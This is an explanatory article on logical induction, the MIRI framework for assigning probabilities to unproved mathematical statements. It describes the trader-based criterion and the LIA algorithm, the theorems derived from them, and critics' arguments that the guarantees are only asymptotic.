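# Known shortcomings and unsolved problems of logical induction

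## How logical induction works and what it guarantees

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which proposes a single condition on such probabilities, gives an algorithm that meets it, and derives many good properties from it. They called the result a partial solution, and critics and sympathisers have since disagreed about how much it solves. Much of the disagreement concerns the exact wording of the condition and the fact that nearly all the properties derived from it are guaranteed to hold only eventually.

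### Uncertainty about facts that are already fixed

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10^100th digit of π, and observes that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. Yet the definition of π fixes the digit, and a person who knows the definition lacks only the computing time to work it out. Uncertainty about what follows from facts or rules one already has is called logical uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight is different, because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell.

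Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and anyone who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability of φ down to 0. Either way, someone who hasn't computed the digit breaks the rules by giving the sensible answer of one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

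Yuan gives the general version. If an assignment of probabilities to sentences obeys the usual rules and gives probability 1 to every axiom in some set, it amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, meaning the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem holds in every model, so it gets probability 1 however hard it is to prove. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove can have a probability between 0 and 1.

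The classical defence of the probability rules is a betting argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A reasoner who breaks the rules will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money (a "Dutch book"). In 1990 the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that no one with a finite mind can be expected to avoid this, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know. Logical induction keeps the betting argument but weakens the requirement. The reasoner may lose money to some bettors, but it may not lose without limit to any betting strategy that a fast program can compute and that risks only a limited sum.

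### Prices, traders and exploitation

To make this exact, Garrabrant and colleagues set up an imaginary market. The setup requires a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, whose sentences can express claims like Goldbach's conjecture or "this program outputs 0 on input 7". It also requires a base theory, written Γ, which is a set of axioms whose consequences the reasoner is trying to predict. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

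The reasoner receives theorems of Γ from a deductive process, D, a program that maintains a finite list of theorems and adds to it over time. The list on day n is called D_n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes D as a theorem prover for some trusted theory. The reasoner's task is to predict theorems before D lists them.

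On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 means a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner must buy and sell at the published prices, in whatever amounts traders want.

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day n, it supplies a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities and a guarded form of division. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot make an order jump from "buy" to "sell". Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those that produce their formula for day n in time polynomial in n. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and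 a stricter limit would give a weaker reasoner that runs faster.

The construction depends on each trader's trades varying continuously with prices, because the market can contain sentences about its own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 0.5 to selling at 0.5 or above, no price would balance buying and selling. When a trader is continuous, the amount it trades must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which it does not trade.

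On a given day, the deductive process may not have settled most of the sentences in a trader's holdings, so logical induction values the holdings separately in each plausible world. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence and agrees, by propositional logic alone, with everything in D_n. Propositional logic covers "and", "or", "not" and "if" but nothing about numbers, so a world in which 1+1=2 is false stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that rules it out. In each plausible world, the holdings are worth the trader's cash plus 1 dollar for every share it owns of a sentence true there, minus 1 dollar for every such share it has sold.

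A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices both φ and its negation ¬φ at $0.40 every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for a total of $0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.20. After a hundred days, the trader is $20 ahead in every plausible world and has never been behind in any, so it exploits the reasoner's prices.

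A trader that reacts to the size of the error is more informative. Let g_n be the gap 1 − P_n(φ) − P_n(¬φ), and let the trader buy g_n shares of each sentence, selling when g_n is negative. The purchase costs g_n × (1 − g_n) and is worth g_n, a gain of g_n². If both prices are 0.4, for example, the gap is 0.2, and the trader pays 0.16 for holdings worth 0.20. Its total worth on day n is g_1² + … + g_n² in every plausible world. This sum is never negative, so if the prices cannot be exploited, it must stay bounded, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero. The prices of φ and ¬φ must therefore sum to 1 in the limit, but they may fail to on any particular day. A gap of 0.2 on each of the first thousand days earns this trader 40 dollars, which is finite and so does not count as exploitation.

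Other trades have no guaranteed profit until the deductive process proves the sentence being traded. Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem first appears on day 31, then on day 30 the sentence is still false in some plausible world, where the trader has lost 15 dollars, the most it can ever lose. From day 31 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth grows by 0.50 dollars a day without limit.

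A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 cost 5 dollars, and once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader who buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and sells each batch at a profit does not meet this condition, because the amount at risk grows without bound, and so does the possible loss across plausible worlds.

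A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D. Any computable sequence that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

### The algorithm LIA

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. This is not obvious, since there are infinitely many traders and they see the prices before they trade. The proof constructs such an inductor, an algorithm named LIA, which has three parts.

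**TradingFirm** merges all the traders into one. It runs through a numbered list of every efficiently computable trader, made by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit or outputs something other than a valid strategy makes no trade that day. Trader k joins on day k as infinitely many copies, one for each whole-dollar budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copy with budget b gets weight 2^(-k-b), so trader 3 with a budget of 2 dollars has weight 1/32. The weights add up to 1. TradingFirm's order for the day is the weighted sum of all these copies' orders. Although this sum has infinitely many terms, it can be computed in finite time, because on any given day a trader's orders are the same for all sufficiently large budgets.

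**Budgeter** caps each copy's losses. If trader k's net worth fell to −b dollars or lower in some plausible world on an earlier day, its copy with budget b stops trading permanently. Otherwise, Budgeter scales down the day's order just enough that the copy's net worth can't fall below −b in any plausible world. It doesn't change the orders of a trader whose net worth stays well above −b in every plausible world.

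Together, these two parts combine all the traders into a single opponent, TradingFirm. It can never lose more than 2 dollars, because that is the total of weight times budget over all copies, but its gains have no such limit. Suppose trader k exploits the prices and its losses always stay below some b. The copy with budget b then makes the same trades, apart from the first few days before trader k joined, so its worth grows without bound. The firm's worth is at least 2^(-k-b) times the copy's worth, minus 2 dollars, so it also grows without bound. Therefore, if any trader exploits the prices, TradingFirm does too.

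**MarketMaker** then sets the day's prices so that TradingFirm has nothing to gain. Before the prices exist, it receives the firm's strategy, which is a continuous function from prices to orders. Suppose a rule adjusts a list of prices by adding to each sentence's price the number of its shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracting the number it would sell), then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Because this rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm can be buying a sentence only if its price is already 1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it, and can be selling only at a price of 0. The firm gains nothing by paying 1 dollar for a share that pays at most 1 dollar, or by giving away a share that it may have to pay out on later.

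The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(-n) dollars on day n, in any world at all. These allowances add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 1 dollar. TradingFirm's worth has a ceiling, so it does not exploit the prices, and hence no efficiently computable trader does. (The same inequality puts a limit on what each single trader can ever win.)

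Suppose two traders trade shares of one sentence. The first has weight 1/4 and orders 0.9 − p shares at price p, so it buys below 0.9 and sells above. The second has weight 1/8 and orders 0.3 − p. Their combined order, 1/4 × (0.9 − p) + 1/8 × (0.3 − p), is zero at p = 0.7. LIA's price is a compromise among the traders that favors those with more weight. Past results also affect the price, because a copy that has lost its budget drops out, while one that has won can place larger orders before Budgeter cuts them.

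### What follows from the criterion

The theorems below hold for every logical inductor, including LIA, provided that Γ is consistent and that the deductive process, in the limit, rules out exactly the worlds that contradict Γ. The standard proof assumes that the prices lack the property in question and constructs a trader that exploits the lapse. These theorems all concern limits because exploitation means making unbounded profit, which a trader can't do from a lapse that happens only finitely often.

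The theorems involve two kinds of limit that are easy to confuse. Some concern the limit price P_∞(φ), which the price of a single sentence φ approaches over time. Others concern an infinite sequence of different sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, P_n(φ_n), as n grows.

**Convergence.** For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) converges to a limit P_∞(φ). If it did not, the price would fall below some level, say 0.4, and rise above some higher level, say 0.6, infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 0.4, sell it when the price next rose above 0.6, and repeat, making at least 0.20 each time without having to predict the swings or ever hold more than one share.

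**Coherence in the limit.** The limit prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1. If Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0. If Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). By a 1964 result of Haim Gaifman, these conditions make P_∞ a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. A logical inductor thus approaches in the limit the logical omniscience that classical probability requires from the start. The laws also constrain sentences that Γ does not decide. For example, if Γ proves that φ implies ψ, then P_∞(φ) cannot exceed P_∞(ψ).

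Getting every theorem right in the limit is not much of an achievement on its own. A program can do it by pricing every sentence at 0 and moving each theorem to 1 when it finds a proof. Abram Demski had already described a computable procedure with fully coherent limits by 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues say the main appeal of logical induction is that its prices become reasonable before the proofs are found.

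**Provability induction.** If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … of theorems of Γ, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, even if proving the theorems takes vastly longer than writing them down. If Γ instead refutes every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Γ cannot prove this in general. For each n, the claim "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. The claim is quick to write down, but checking it might take until day 2^n. A logical inductor nevertheless comes to price the nth claim near 1 by day n. If this has begun to happen by n = 40, the price could be accurate about a trillion days before the proof is found. *Logical Induction* compares the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking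 enough of the earlier ones.

The theorem guarantees that for every margin ε there is a day N after which P_n(φ_n) is always within ε of 1. It doesn't limit how large N may be, so the price may still be far from 1 at n = 40. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that "in a timely manner" means that the price is right by day n once n is past N, and that N may be very late.

**Learning pseudorandom frequencies.** Some sequences, apparently including the digits of π, follow no pattern that a fast program can find. A sequence of sentences that Γ can decide is pseudorandom with frequency p if, whenever an efficient rule picks out an infinite part of it, the proportion of true sentences among those picked tends to p. The rule may look at market prices. Formally, it gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. For any efficiently computable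 pseudorandom sequence with frequency p, P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

Let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit for any but the smallest n. If no efficient rule can pick out the 7s, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 0.1, the common-sense answer. This condition is an assumption, and Yuan notes that it is still an open problem whether the digits of π are even evenly distributed. The 0.1 applies before the deductive process settles φ_n, after which the price of φ_n goes to 0 or 1.

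The proof again uses a trader. If the price kept dipping to 0.05 while one sentence in ten was true, the trader could buy at every dip, paying 0.05 for shares that return 0.10 on average. It limits its risk by never holding more than one share in total on unsettled sentences. Provability induction is the special case p = 1.

**Non-dogmatism.** If Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0. An independent sentence, one that Γ neither proves nor refutes, therefore has a limit price strictly between 0 and 1.

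The trader behind this theorem starts with 1 dollar. It buys a share of φ when the price is under 1/2, another when it is under 1/4, another under 1/8, and so on. If the price sank to 0, the trader could buy any number of shares for less than 1 dollar in total. After twenty purchases, its holdings would be worth more than 19 dollars in any plausible world where φ is true, and such a world always exists because Γ never refutes φ. Nobody ever pays out on these shares, but the gain on paper is enough because the definition of exploitation counts worth in plausible worlds.

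If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so a logical inductor over it gives "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a limit price strictly between 0 and 1. This result does not determine whether the price is high or low. The guarantee is stronger for finite versions of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

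Non-dogmatism also has stronger forms. If a program can list a set of further axioms consistent with Γ, even an infinite set, then the limit price of the conjunction of the first n axioms stays above some fixed positive number for every n. The limit price of any sentence that Γ does not refute is at least C × 2^(-κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a constant, the same for all sentences. A related result compares the limit prices with the universal semimeasure, Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor of bit sequences, which weights every program by its simplicity. If the language contains symbols for a sequence of bits about which Γ has no information, the limit prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it.

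Garrabrant and colleagues derive several other properties in the same way. When Γ proves for each n that exactly one of several sentences is true, the prices of those sentences on day n approach a sum of 1, even if no one can yet tell which is true. If the proportion of truths among the decidable sentences priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 0.8. The self-referring sentence χ from earlier, restated for each day n, has a price on day n that tends to 0.5, so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. Today's price for a sentence comes to match the inductor's current expectation of its later price. Conditioning the prices on a further sentence that Γ does not refute gives a logical inductor over Γ plus that sentence.

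## The view that logical induction is a real but partial solution

The case for logical induction is largely that many desirable properties follow from one condition. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists had asked for many of these properties separately since 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such requirements, which they call desiderata, and judged their own theory against the list. They claim success on twelve, admit failure on three, and call the remaining two cases "interesting but unclear".

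### The seventeen desiderata

The verdicts below are the authors' own, and each success is labeled with the sense in which it holds. "In the limit" means that the limit prices P_∞ have the property. "Eventually" means that, for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, the prices on day n get arbitrarily close to meeting the requirement as n grows.

| | A good reasoner should | Logical induction |
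|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute its probabilities by some program | yes |
| 2 | approach logically consistent probabilities | in the limit |
| 3 | respect logical relations among sentences it cannot yet settle | eventually |
| 4 | match its probabilities to how often similar claims are true | eventually |
| 5 | be right about 80 per cent of the time when it says 80 per cent | eventually, if the frequency of truth settles |
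| 6 | avoid certainty without proof | in the limit |
| 7 | leave some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | in the limit |
| 8 | do as well as the universal semimeasure, given enough time | in the limit |
| 9 | have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | eventually |
| 10 | know its own beliefs | eventually |
| 11 | expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | eventually |
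| 12 | resist Dutch books in practice | yes, by definition |
| 13 | grow certain of a universal claim as it sees all the instances | no |
| 14 | run fast enough to use | no |
| 15 | direct its thinking to the claims that matter for a decision | no |
| 16 | answer sensibly about impossible premises | unclear |
| 17 | count old evidence in favour of a new theory | unclear |

In 1950 Good asked for a computable method and for a weaker form of consistency that a limited reasoner could achieve. Gaifman defined consistency in the limit precisely in 1964. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the ban on Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two goals, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and then proved that ten others follow.

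They take this as evidence for the criterion, much as the classical Dutch book argument supports probability theory by deriving many rules from one. The evidence is good, but counting ten theorems probably overstates it. The criterion rules out any lapse that a fast program could profit from, so most of the work in each proof is finding a strategy that exploits the lapse. It is more surprising that a computable reasoner can satisfy such a broad condition.

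The word "eventually" weakens some guarantees more than others. One requirement is that a reasoner respect logical relations. For example, the claims that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7 cannot both be true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner with consistent limits could still give each claim a probability of 100 per cent until it finished running the program, and they want a theory that does better. Logical induction does better only over a whole sequence of inputs. On day n, the prices of the two claims about input n must add up to at most about 1 once n is large. A logical inductor may still give both claims about input 7 a probability of 100 per cent.

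For calibration, the weaker guarantee is about the best possible. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give every sentence a probability of one half. Suppose the sentences in the block of 1,000 are true. Then at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the share of truths drops to 10 per cent or less. The reasoner looks badly calibrated at both points, although its probabilities were right. For such sequences the theorem guarantees only that the average price and the frequency of truth come arbitrarily close infinitely often.

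The self-trust theorem also has an exception, and here the exception is an improvement. When a logical inductor considers the case in which its later price for φ will be above 0.95, it eventually gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 in that case, even if it now thinks φ unlikely. But some sentences are about their own later price. If φ is the sentence "my price on that later day will be below 0.5", then a later price of 0.5 or more makes φ false. Deferring to that price would be an error, and a logical inductor doesn't do it.

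### The items it fails or leaves unclear

Gaifman's requirement for universal claims is that a reasoner's belief in "for every x, such-and-such holds" should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances and no exceptions. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is such a claim, since it amounts to "for every n, no proof of n symbols ends in a contradiction". If the claim is true, the deductive process eventually confirms every instance. The limit price still stays below 1, because the deductive process does not rule out models of the axioms that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers, and in some of those models a non-standard number encodes a contradiction.

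No algorithm can fix this without giving up something else, because no computable method can combine consistency in the limit with Gaifman's requirement. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that a computable method that avoids dogmatism cannot satisfy even a very weak form of consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability. One benefit of their choice is that the prices never rule out a sentence that the axioms leave open, so one can later add that sentence as a new axiom and continue.

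LIA is clearly far too slow to be practical, and users cannot direct it to look for evidence about a particular conjecture. It is unclear whether LIA can reason well from false premises, such as the negation of Fermat's last theorem.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and physicists then counted it as strong evidence for the theory. Bayes' theorem seems to rule this out. If the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1, so P(T | e) = P(T) and e does not make the theory T more probable.

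The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's essay, suggests that the reasoner in such cases does learn something new, namely that the theory yields the evidence. He imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the area of a ring, but didn't know that the formula gives it. If the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1, the person's confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

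An update of this kind requires uncertainty about logical facts, which logical induction allows. But in LIA, a trader that joins on day k starts with only the weight set by its place in the list, and gets no credit for the profits its strategy would have made on earlier days. A new strategy that fits the whole past record therefore has to gain influence through later trades.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

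Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer their algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, which shifts weight towards hypotheses that predict well. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the same general method on a small scale when they combine many models and give the accurate ones more weight. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar pattern for reasoning about logical facts.

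The comparison is exact in several respects. Solomonoff's predictor receives only a string of 0s and 1s and must work out what is producing them. LIA's input is almost as bare. If we number the basic sentences of arithmetic, the theorem prover might report one day that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true, and that sentence 8517 is false. LIA learns accurate prices for claims about numbers and programs from such messages alone. In both theories, the reasoner's success comes from competition among all the programs on an infinite list.

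However, each of Solomonoff's hypotheses predicts the data, while a trader need not predict anything. One trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive, without any information about what φ means. Each trader can thus correct one small inconsistency in the prices, and the corrections combine into a model that no single trader could have produced.

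Logical induction also gives positive probability to the axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true together, which Solomonoff's method does not. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes the obvious way to apply Solomonoff's method to arithmetic: list all the sentences, let each bit stand for the truth or falsity of one sentence, and condition on the axioms. There are infinitely many axioms, and the universal semimeasure gives their joint truth probability zero, so it cannot be conditioned on them. If that probability were positive, a program with access to coin tosses would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent list of arithmetical truths and falsehoods extending the axioms, which is known to be impossible. The limit prices of a logical inductor avoid this problem because no program can approximate them from below, whereas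 a program can approximate the semimeasure that way.

The comparison with Solomonoff induction is still only a hope on the practical side. Working methods that resemble Solomonoff's ideal are weaker evidence than a working method derived from it, and the 2016 paper derives no working method for logical uncertainty. Another difference is that Solomonoff induction gives more weight to simple programs, whereas LIA weights each trader by its place in a list whose order the paper leaves open. Someone could sort the list by program length, but the theorems hold for every order and so give no reason to expect a sensible order to do much better.

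Soares, one of the five authors, was replying to anonymous reviewers of three earlier papers from his institute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had asked for the reviews. One reviewer objected that algorithms which enumerate all proofs take exponential time. Soares answered that the existing ideals of induction give no guidance about mathematical conjectures even though they are uncomputable, so a computable method is progress however slow it is. He describes the strategy as starting from Solomonoff induction "and working inwards".

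### Logical induction as an existence proof

The most common complaint about logical induction is that its guarantees are asymptotic. Its defenders reply that many results in theoretical computer science are also asymptotic, and that this one should count as an existence proof that a computable reasoner can have all these long-run properties at once.

The proof that a logical inductor exists is more significant because the history suggests that one might not have existed. Before logical induction, as Soares recounts, the institute had two separate methods. One, from the paper *Inductive Coherence*, respected logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other had probabilities adding up to at most 1. The other learned statistical patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of π. The simple brute-force methods for each property were not compatible, and attempts to combine the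 properties led to logical induction. The reviewers had seen only the earlier papers. One of them was "not extremely impressed" by *Inductive Coherence*, and Soares agreed that neither precursor was compelling alone.

Defenders also point to statistical learning theory. As a sample grows, choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on it leads to the best hypothesis in a class, provided the class has a finite "VC dimension", a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. Neural networks of a fixed size can meet this condition, but finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. Engineers instead use gradient descent, a faster search that often works well for reasons theorists only partly understand. An efficient algorithm similar to logical induction might likewise work on some large natural class of problems.

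This parallel makes logical induction look somewhat better than it is. The learning-theory result includes a formula for how large a sample is enough, but the logical induction criterion has no such formula. A closer precedent is David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on the "merging of opinions", which shows that under certain conditions two Bayesian reasoners who see the same data come to make the same predictions. It also gave no rate of convergence, but it became a foundation for later work. On this view, a weak property that is hard to prove is a reasonable first step towards a stronger one.

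LIA already has a stronger property than the criterion requires. TradingFirm can never be worth more than 1 dollar, and its other copies can lose at most 2 dollars in total, so trader k's copy with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 3 with a budget of 2 dollars, the limit is 96 dollars. This resembles the bounds on total error in the theory of online learning, where an algorithm makes predictions one at a time and learns from each outcome. The bound limits how much a trader can gain from LIA's mistakes, but not when the mistakes occur. It also grows quickly with k, reaching about 12.6 million dollars for trader 20 with the same budget.

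### What would count as a solution

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that there is no agreed test for a solution to logical uncertainty. Researchers list desirable properties for lack of a better test, and how well a proposal satisfies the list depends on how one formalizes each property as a theorem. The authors also allow that readers may disagree about properties that hold only asymptotically or with errors that vanish slowly.

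Logical induction is a strong candidate for a consistent ideal to replace the all-knowing reasoner of probability theory. Its developers expect that it can already stand in for that reasoner in theoretical work in game theory and economics. It is much weaker as an explanation of why mathematicians believe particular conjectures. Corfield gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. They then came to believe both, although the evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture.

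Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another of the 2016 authors, replied to Corfield that a logical inductor does learn analogies in one sense. If a fast program can list pairs of hard sentences, one about each of two kinds of object, and the sentences in each pair are usually both true or both false, then the inductor's prices for the paired sentences will come to track each other, except where it has found a more accurate way to price them. He added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making good guesses, then presumably a fast program could trade on it, and the inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of paired lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

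Yuan thinks Corfield's question belongs mainly to cognitive science. He argues that logical induction concerns how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason, and that we can compare people with that standard afterwards. But the ideal mathematician also needs a reasonable opinion about the Poincaré conjecture before anyone proves it. The conjecture is a single sentence, while the theorems about learning ahead of proof all concern sequences of sentences. For one provable sentence, the criterion guarantees that the price tends to 1, which a program that waits for the proof could also achieve.

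## The view that the criterion is too weak to tell us much

The most detailed attack on logical induction came from a critic who signed himself Rob. He had published an essay on Tumblr, and after someone linked to it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site for researchers, he defended it there as IAFF User 240. He objected to the definition of exploitation that all the theorems rest on, and to the informal arguments for its importance, but he didn't dispute that the theorems follow from their premises. He wrote that hearing that something is a logical inductor "tells me nothing about its finite-time properties".

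This complaint is separate from the undisputed point that LIA is slow. *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the theory by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)" and also says that it "outpaces deduction". Most readers will take the second phrase as a claim about what happens by some date, but the criterion doesn't specify any dates.

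### A test with only two outcomes

In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sums up the criterion as the demand that no polynomial-time trader should make an infinite amount of money. This is a yes-or-no condition. If a trader can profit from an error in the prices, the market must eventually "plug the hole", in Rob's phrase, but it satisfies the criterion equally well whether it does so on day 10 or day 10^100.

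If LIA's prices for the first billion days were replaced with 0.5 for every sentence, including "1+1=2", the altered prices would still meet the criterion. A trader can win only a finite sum in a billion days, so any trader that exploited the altered prices would have to make its unlimited profit afterwards, against LIA's own prices. A second trader could then skip the first billion days, make the same trades after that, and exploit LIA, which the existence proof rules out. The same argument works for any finite number of days, so the criterion by itself places no restriction on the prices that anyone will ever see. This part of Rob's case therefore follows directly from the definition.

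### One guarantee at a time

Rob next considers what happens when someone wants many good properties at once. His argument depends on the distinction in analysis between pointwise and uniform convergence.

Imagine a market with infinitely many errors, where error k costs the market 40 cents a day until it disappears on day 10^k. Every error eventually disappears, so the errors converge to zero pointwise, meaning one by one. But by day 1,000,000 only the first six have gone, and on any day infinitely many remain. Suppose instead that on day n every error is smaller than 1/n dollars, so that by day 100 all of them are below one cent. These errors converge uniformly, because for any threshold above zero there is a single day after which all of them are below it.

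The criterion's guarantees are pointwise because it applies to each trader separately. Rob argued that a uniform guarantee would require knowing how quickly the market limits each trader's gains, which the definition of exploitation leaves out. For example, provability induction guarantees that for each easily generated sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. But there is no day by which these prices are close to 1 for every such sequence. On any day N, LIA gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so it prices some theorem s at 0. Consider the sequence that repeats "1+1=2" forever, except that its Nth member is s. A fast program can generate this sequence and every member is a theorem, yet LIA prices the Nth member at 0 on day N.

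The difficulty looks smaller for a finite collection of traders, because the latest of their dates is late enough for all of them. In the example above, day 10^10 is late enough for the first ten errors. The criterion guarantees that such a date exists but gives no way to find it.

Rob traced the problem to TradingFirm, the part of LIA that merges all the traders into one. Trader k joins on day k, so by any given day only finitely many traders have affected the prices. Someone who knows that some trader would profit if the market missed a particular pattern can't tell from the criterion whether that trader has arrived yet. Vadim Kosoy, who had written a paper applying similar ideas to forecasting, replied that late arrival is not essential. In his own construction the traders' bets are bounded, and he could have included all of them from the start. This answers the objection about late arrival,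 but a trader present from the first day with a weight of 2^(-1,000,000) has about as much influence on that day's price as an absent one.

Another participant gave a better reply, agreeing that the guarantees are pointwise but pointing out that a single trader can do a lot. The trader described earlier buys φ and ¬φ together when their prices sum to less than 1, and sells them when the sum is more. One trader could do this on day n for the first n sentences in some list. If it trades in proportion to each gap, it earns the sum of the squares of all n gaps that day, in every plausible world. Its total earnings can't grow without limit, so its daily earnings must shrink to zero. Once they stay below 0.0001 dollars, all n gaps are smaller than 0.01 on the same day, so one trader has enforced the rule on a growing set of sentences at once. The participant said a trader could also combine proof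 searches and statistical patterns, among other things, in this way.

So it is an exaggeration to say that each trader represents one isolated error. The reply shows that the market will eventually get more things right. But the combined trader has its own place in the list, and it is still unknown when the market will correct the errors that trader exploits.

### Newton's method and the list of fractions

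Defenders had said that theoretical computer science is full of asymptotic results, and that many of them led to practical methods. Rob answered with two ways to find a root of a function f, meaning a number x where f(x) = 0.

The first is Newton's method, which follows the slope of the function from the current guess to a better one. For f(x) = x² − 2, whose positive root is √2, starting at 3/2 gives 17/12, then 577/408, which is correct to five decimal places. One more step gives eleven correct places.

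The other method lists all the fractions in any order, evaluates f at one fraction per step, and keeps the best so far. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, so this converges too. If the list orders the positive fractions by the sum of numerator and denominator, it takes nearly 300,000 evaluations to find one as close as 577/408, which Newton's method reached in two steps. A worse order could start with a trillion fractions above 100 and still converge. The list's guarantee is even more general than that of Newton's method, which can fail from a bad starting point. Rob described such a method as "just trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria but not the intuitions behind them".

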